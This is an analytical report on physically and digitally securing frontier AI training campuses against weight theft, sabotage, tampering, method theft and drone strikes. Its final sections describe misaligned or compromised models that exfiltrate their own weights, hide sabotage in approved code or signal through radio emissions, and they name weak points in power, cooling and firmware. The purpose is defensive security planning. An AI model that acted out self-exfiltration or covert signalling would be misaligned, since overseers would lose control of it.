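The main advantage of full hardening is that plaintext weights never leave the guarded area. Spare machines, test clusters and the machines that generate samples for reinforcement learning can all be inside it. Staff do not have to track which halls hold a copy of the weights, and assigning a job to the wrong machines does not put the weights in an unguarded building.

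Security boundaries inside a cluster are also hard to enforce during training. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that most security standards assume a defender can inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a site. But most traffic in a training cluster flows between accelerators, at volumes that make inspection difficult, and the networks connecting them lack places where a defender could inspect or block it.

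The strongest call for a purpose-built secure site comes from Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a determined state. Nevo asks the US government to build full-scale SL5 data centers at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, private partners would help run them, and only vetted people needed to operate them could enter.

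Nevo doubts that companies will do this without help. A developer bears only part of the harm from a stolen model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind a rival that does not. The cost estimates above support the second point, since a competitor could spend even 5 percent of a campus's cost on about 20,000 accelerators instead.

Nevo proposes starting below gigawatt scale. The plan begins with a study that would cover converting existing sites, followed by small pilots that run models but do no pretraining. The IAPS report supports early investment but doesn't specify whether the security perimeter should enclose one hall or the whole campus.

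### More people inside the line

The best argument against a large perimeter is that it lets in many people. Suppose, for illustration, that each cleared employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working for a foreign state. The chance that a staff of *n* people includes at least one spy is then 1 − 0.999^*n*.

| Cleared staff | At least one spy | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (storage room) | 1% | Less than 0.01% |
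| 320 (campus, low estimate) | 27% | 4% |
| 3,100 (campus, high estimate) | 96% | 82% |

The two-person rule helps a lot at the lower staffing level, because a lone spy always has an honest colleague nearby. At the higher level, the developer should assume several spies have been hired, but it can still assign partners at random and at short notice so that two spies rarely work together. The calculation treats each person as an independent risk, but a state that had placed one agent would probably try to recruit that agent's usual partner.

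Better vetting would reduce the risk, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is sufficient at SL5 without help from the government. They call for new checks on the highest tier every 13 months, which for 3,100 people means almost 240 checks a month. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people. A campus with hundreds of technicians can do that only if the technicians can repair the machines without being able to read what is in them.

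A developer can reduce the danger without shrinking the campus by encrypting traffic and drives, keeping failed parts on site, and dividing the staff so that each team can enter only one or two buildings. With 18 separate teams, a spy could reach fewer machines and would have fewer possible accomplices. But every building holds the same weights during pretraining, so one spy in any building might be enough to steal them.

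### How Y-12 moved its fence

The US nuclear weapons complex has long had to decide how much ground to guard, and its sites use nested areas, each with stricter rules than the one around it. At the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which makes uranium parts for nuclear weapons, a fence with sensors surrounds a high-security "protected area". Inside it, tighter boundaries surround the buildings that contain weapons-grade uranium.

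Y-12 consolidated its stored uranium in one fortified building, the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, which opened in 2010. The protected area still included old buildings at its west end that had yet to be demolished and cleaned up. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the site, wanted to move the fence so that cleanup crews could work without special clearances.

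Shrinking the protected area at Y-12 took more than a decade. NNSA halted the project in January 2014 and withdrew its funding request for the following year, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 13* (2014). Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 32 No. 16* reported that construction began in April 2021, with plans to remove about 70 of the area's 150 acres by July 2025 for $160 million. The investment had reached $260 million when major construction ended in February 2026, according to Y-12 National Security Complex's *Major construction concludes on West End Protected Area Reduction Project at Y-12*.

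The smaller perimeter may still pay for itself. NNSA (2026) projects savings of $300 million to $500 million because workers at the old buildings no longer need special clearances. Much of the benefit at an AI campus would also come from the people who could work outside the perimeter.

However, uranium is easier to confine than weights. Y-12 can lock most of its uranium away and take out only what a job requires, while a training run needs the weights in thousands of racks at every step. Inspectors can also weigh uranium and notice if some is missing, but an inventory wouldn't reveal that someone had copied the weights, because the originals would still be there.

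A uranium storehouse therefore resembles a vault for finished models and old checkpoints. An accelerator hall is more like the buildings where Y-12 processes uranium, which remain inside the fence. NNSA is replacing some of those buildings, which date from the Second World War, with a new Uranium Processing Facility. Its project manager estimated in 2024 that it would cost $10.3 billion, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Consolidating storage let Y-12 guard less land, but it must still protect the buildings where people work with uranium.

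## What do the designs do against sabotage, tampering and theft of methods?

Whole-campus hardening protects against more than the theft of weights, so its value depends on what else the developer fears. Thiergart and colleagues base their physical rules on the government's rules for secret facilities. They propose one subset for developers worried only about stolen weights and keys, and another for those also worried about sabotage, stolen research methods and AI models acting on their own. Their draft doesn't yet list which rules belong to which subset, so a developer cannot use it to compare the costs of the two.

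According to the designs, a state has strong incentives either to get the most advanced models or to keep a rival from having them. It could do the second by destroying a campus or corrupting the model, without stealing the weights.

### What would stop a training run?

A saboteur can stop a run without entering an accelerator hall by attacking the substations that supply the campus with electricity. Their large transformers are usually custom-built and can take a year or more to replace. If the reference campus had only one substation and lost it, all 5,500 racks would stop.

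Losing the cooling would stop the machines almost as fast. Each of the 18 buildings gives off about 56 megawatts of heat, enough to warm 100 cubic meters of water by 10°C in 75 seconds, so the accelerators would have to shut down within minutes if the pumps failed. A hacker might cause this failure through the computers that control the pumps. Guo and Tomlinson list attacks on power and cooling systems among the ways to take a data center out of service.

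One building holds about 22 of the 390 replicas, so damage that disabled it would slow the run by about 6 percent if the training software could carry on without those replicas. Cutting the fiber to one building would have a similar effect, but destroying the central switches could stop the whole run.

A storage vault protects the work already done but not the machines needed to continue it. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a 90-day run would lose at most half an hour of training, but the developer would need somewhere else to finish it. If the developer's only other site were a tenth of the size, the last 45 days of the run would take 450 days.

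The saved checkpoint also has to survive the attack, so at least one copy should be off site. Sending 32 terabytes over a 100-gigabit link takes about 43 minutes, and encryption keeps the copy secret. Preserving the keys is harder. If the developer followed RAND's advice to have no recovery route for keys, and its only HSMs were destroyed with the campus, nobody could read the backup. Spare HSMs and the custodians' key shares therefore need to be stored in different places, which gives a thief more places to attack.

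Other security devices, such as "fail-closed" encryptors, involve the same conflict. These cut a network link when they break instead of letting data through unencrypted, which protects against theft but could let a saboteur cause an outage. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to provide backups for them.

### Strikes on Gulf data centers in 2026

The best-documented physical attacks on data centers in 2026 are Iran's strikes on Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. These were general-purpose cloud sites, much smaller than a gigawatt AI campus.

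On March 1, objects struck a UAE data center and started a fire. According to 404 Media, the fire department cut power to the building and its generators while it fought the fire. AWS later said that drones had directly hit two sites in the UAE and that a drone landing near a Bahrain site had damaged it. The company reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026).

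AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers separated so that one accident should not disable two zones. The strikes seriously impaired two of the three UAE zones. The third kept working, but some of its services depended on the damaged zones, according to an AWS notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

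The disruption lasted for months:

- On March 23, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region for the second time that month, according to The National (2026).
- On April 30, AWS said that neither region could support customers' applications and that repairs would take several months, as Tanna reported for Reuters.
- In July, Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site. Morales (2026), in *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, notes that AWS had been running its operations elsewhere since early April.
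- On September 15, 198 days after the first strike, AWS said it could not restore data stored only in one of the UAE zones. Bahrain was still effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

Most customers had recovered by then, using backups or data they could still copy to other regions. An AI developer with an off-site checkpoint would also keep its model. But if it lost a gigawatt campus, it would have to find another 396,000 accelerators, whereas a cloud customer can rent a few servers elsewhere. An outage as long as the Gulf's would last more than twice as long as a three-month training run.

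### Walls against drones and missiles

Red Zone rules are meant to stop intruders, eavesdropping and stray signals. Thiergart and colleagues set no requirement for withstanding a blast or an air attack. Even with radio shielding, a standard wall of wallboard on metal studs would do little against an explosive drone. Reinforced concrete would stop more fragments and perhaps a small drone, but a cruise missile can carry hundreds of kilograms of explosive. Even a hall that survived would stop working if the attack destroyed the chillers or transformers outside.

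Hardening works better against saboteurs on the ground. Fences, searches and guards make it hard to bring explosives to a pump room, and the two-person rule makes it harder for an employee to wreck machines unnoticed. This requires the developer to guard the substations and cooling plant as well as the halls. A saboteur could still attack the transmission lines, which run for miles beyond any fence.

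The UAE is rethinking its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus because of the war, according to six people cited in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The original plan was a single ten-square-mile campus. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a network of smaller, hardened sites will replace it. The new plan may also include drone and missile defenses, according to PostToday's *UAE ทบทวนแผนดาต้าเซ็นเตอร์ AI หลังถูกอิหร่านโจมตีโครงสร้างพื้นฐาน* (2026).

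*UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that the government is also considering putting infrastructure underground. That would protect the accelerators, the most expensive part of the site. However, a buried gigawatt campus would still have to release its heat at the surface and bring in power from outside, so an attacker could shut it down by hitting the cooling or power equipment. The developer could probably repair that equipment sooner than it could replace the accelerators.

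Splitting a campus makes it harder to destroy but easier to steal from. A missile that destroyed one of ten equal sites would leave 90 percent of the computing capacity. But if the sites trained together using a low-communication method, each would hold a full copy of the model and need its own state-level guards. A developer within range of hostile missiles might accept the extra risk of theft. In Indiana, where an air attack is much less likely, concentrating the guards on one campus makes more sense.

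### How could someone corrupt the model from outside?

Tampering can do more lasting harm than an outage because the developer may keep using the corrupted model. For example, poisoned training data can teach a model a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

A small enclave is exposed to tampering because its data, code and hardware all come from outside. Leaving data preparation in ordinary halls saves money but gives an attacker an easier place to alter the data. A storage vault can check that nobody has changed a checkpoint since the developer saved it, but if the training was corrupt, the vault will preserve a corrupt model.

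**Code signing** proves that an approved person or system released a program and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the program is safe. Guo and Tomlinson cite a 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, through a malicious package called torchtriton that PyTorch depended on. A developer who signed a program containing that package would have approved the attacker's code. Testing before signing reduces this risk, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may design code to fool the AI models that review it.

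**Hardware inspection** includes X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to test the security features of a sample of accelerators before accepting them. Sampling is good at finding widespread tampering but likely to miss a few altered chips. The table shows the chance that a random 1 percent sample of the reference campus's 396,000 accelerators includes at least one altered chip.

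| Altered accelerators | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

The inspector would still have to recognize the alteration. A single altered accelerator can affect the whole run, because its gradients go into the average that every replica applies. If it sent false gradients and the software did not reject them, they would alter all 390 copies of the weights that the accelerator handles.

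Chips can also make such errors by accident. Guo and Tomlinson describe "silent data corruption", in which a defective processor gets a calculation wrong without reporting a fault. Google looks for it with software checks, hardware screening and redundancy. Repeating some calculations on a second machine would also catch crude tampering, but an attacker could make the errors rare enough to escape most checks.

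Firmware is a particularly good place to hide malicious code because it runs beneath the operating system and can survive a full reinstallation of that system. Guo and Tomlinson single out the baseboard management controller, a small processor on each server that lets administrators restart the machine and change its firmware remotely. An attacker who controlled these processors across a campus could tamper with the servers or switch them all off. The developer therefore has to protect the management network as strongly as the training network.

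**Data screening** in the SL5 draft's staging area uses automated detectors and human reviewers, who check all or a sample of what the detectors quarantine. If a developer collected 20 billion documents and the detectors flagged one in a thousand, reviewing all 20 million flagged documents at one minute each would take about 185 people working for a year.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detectors of poisoned data are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They want developers to record which version of the detector screened each piece of data, so they can scan it again when detection improves. If a later scan finds poison, the developer may have to go back to a checkpoint saved before the model saw that data, which is a good reason to keep old checkpoints in a vault.

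Whole-campus hardening would protect the machines that prepare data and limit who could touch the hardware after delivery. It would not protect the websites the data came from or the factories that made the chips, so the developer would need signing, inspection and screening whichever boundary it chose.

### Methods are in code, documents and people's heads

Research methods are harder to enclose than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems "algorithmic insights". They report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who took two years' worth of a rival's unpublished methods could match the rival's results with an eighth of the computing power they would otherwise need.

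A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs accelerators, data and engineers to apply a stolen method. However, the method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. A thief who steals weights can also work out some of the methods used to make them.

Some of the most valuable methods are very short, so limiting outgoing data does little to protect them. Experts at a 2025 RAND workshop said that an idea like the one behind the transformer, the architecture of most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Even a 50,000-line training program is only about 2 megabytes, which would take 16 seconds to send at 1 megabit a second.

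Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal methods. RAND's list for weights supplied 38 of them, and the other six are new.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 3 | Exploiting an unknown software flaw |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Exploiting a flaw in the login system |
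| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding a less secure copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Getting restricted code from an AI coding assistant |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Drawing out an employee in conversation |
| Access to data or networks | 9 | Reading a screen from its reflection |
| Physical access | 9 | Looking over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Targeting a vendor that has the information |

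The workshop's experts were most worried about human intelligence, which includes bribery, blackmail and employees who talk too much. They thought even a hobbyist could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

RAND matches five levels of protection for methods to the five classes of attacker. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds formal classification, insider-threat programs and divided networks. At levels 4 and 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, some of which may need government support. The main principle throughout is compartmentalization, dividing the research so that few people know all of it.

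An isolated weight enclave can't protect a method that a researcher remembers. Hardening the accelerator halls protects the code that runs there, but many of the people who wrote it work in offices elsewhere. Red Zones in those offices, as in the SL5 draft, would protect documents and screens, but employees could still talk after work or take a job with a competitor. For a developer mainly worried about its methods, dividing up the research and vetting the researchers would be a better use of money than hardening more accelerator halls.

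### What if the model tries to copy itself out?

Thiergart and colleagues also consider models that are misaligned (pursuing aims their developer did not intend) or that an attacker has compromised. Such a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the site. They treat this as a distinct kind of insider threat. Many of the defenses against states would also help, but their first version includes none designed specifically for it.

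Door guards are less useful against a model already running inside the building, unless it persuades a person to carry something out. Limits on data and code matter more. A hardware cap on the rate of outgoing data slows the transfer of weights whether a person or a model sends them. Allowing only signed code to run in the enclave also helps, because a model that can only produce text has no direct way to read its own weights file. Shielding may matter too, since Thiergart and colleagues warn that an advanced model could vary its machines' radio emissions to communicate secretly.

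Sabotage of research is harder to stop because the model can hide it in work it is supposed to do. If a model writes a subtle flaw into security software and the developer signs it, the flaw enters the enclave as approved code. Guo and Tomlinson, who also describe AI agents as insiders, recommend human approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. But people could not check everything. The 100,000 research agents in the earlier example would produce 5 million tokens a second, and it would take nearly a million people to keep up with reading them. The developer would have to rely on samples, automated tests and other models.

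### The four boundaries compared

The last column assumes that the chip-level boundary can withstand an attack by a state, but current products cannot. The table also assumes that the compute enclave caps outgoing data and runs only signed code.

| Threat | Storage vault | Compute enclave | Whole-campus hardening | Chip-level boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Weak during training, because working copies are outside | Strong, if it includes every machine that reads the weights | Strong, because every copy is behind guards, though more insiders have access | Strong, because plaintext exists only inside sealed hardware |
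| Sabotage on the ground | Saves checkpoints but not computing capacity | Partial, because power and cooling may be outside | Strong inside the fence, but power lines remain exposed | None, because a saboteur does not need to read the weights |
| Drones and missiles | Saves checkpoints if copies and keys are also off site | Weak, because its walls are built to stop people | Weak, because its walls are no stronger and the campus is a large target | None, because sealed chips still need power, cooling and a building |
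| Tampering | Weak, because it can preserve a model that is already corrupt | Partial, because data and hardware come from outside | Partial, because it guards data preparation but not the original sources | Partial, because it blocks unsigned code but not poisoned data |
| Theft of methods | None, because methods are also in code, documents and people | Weak, because it protects the code inside but not what researchers know | Weak, because many researchers work elsewhere | Weak, because it can hide running code but not documents or conversations |
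| A model copying itself out | Weak, because the running model is outside | Partial, because the cap slows copying but does not stop it | Weak without a cap, because guards do not stop network traffic | Partial, because the model could still exploit flaws in approved code |
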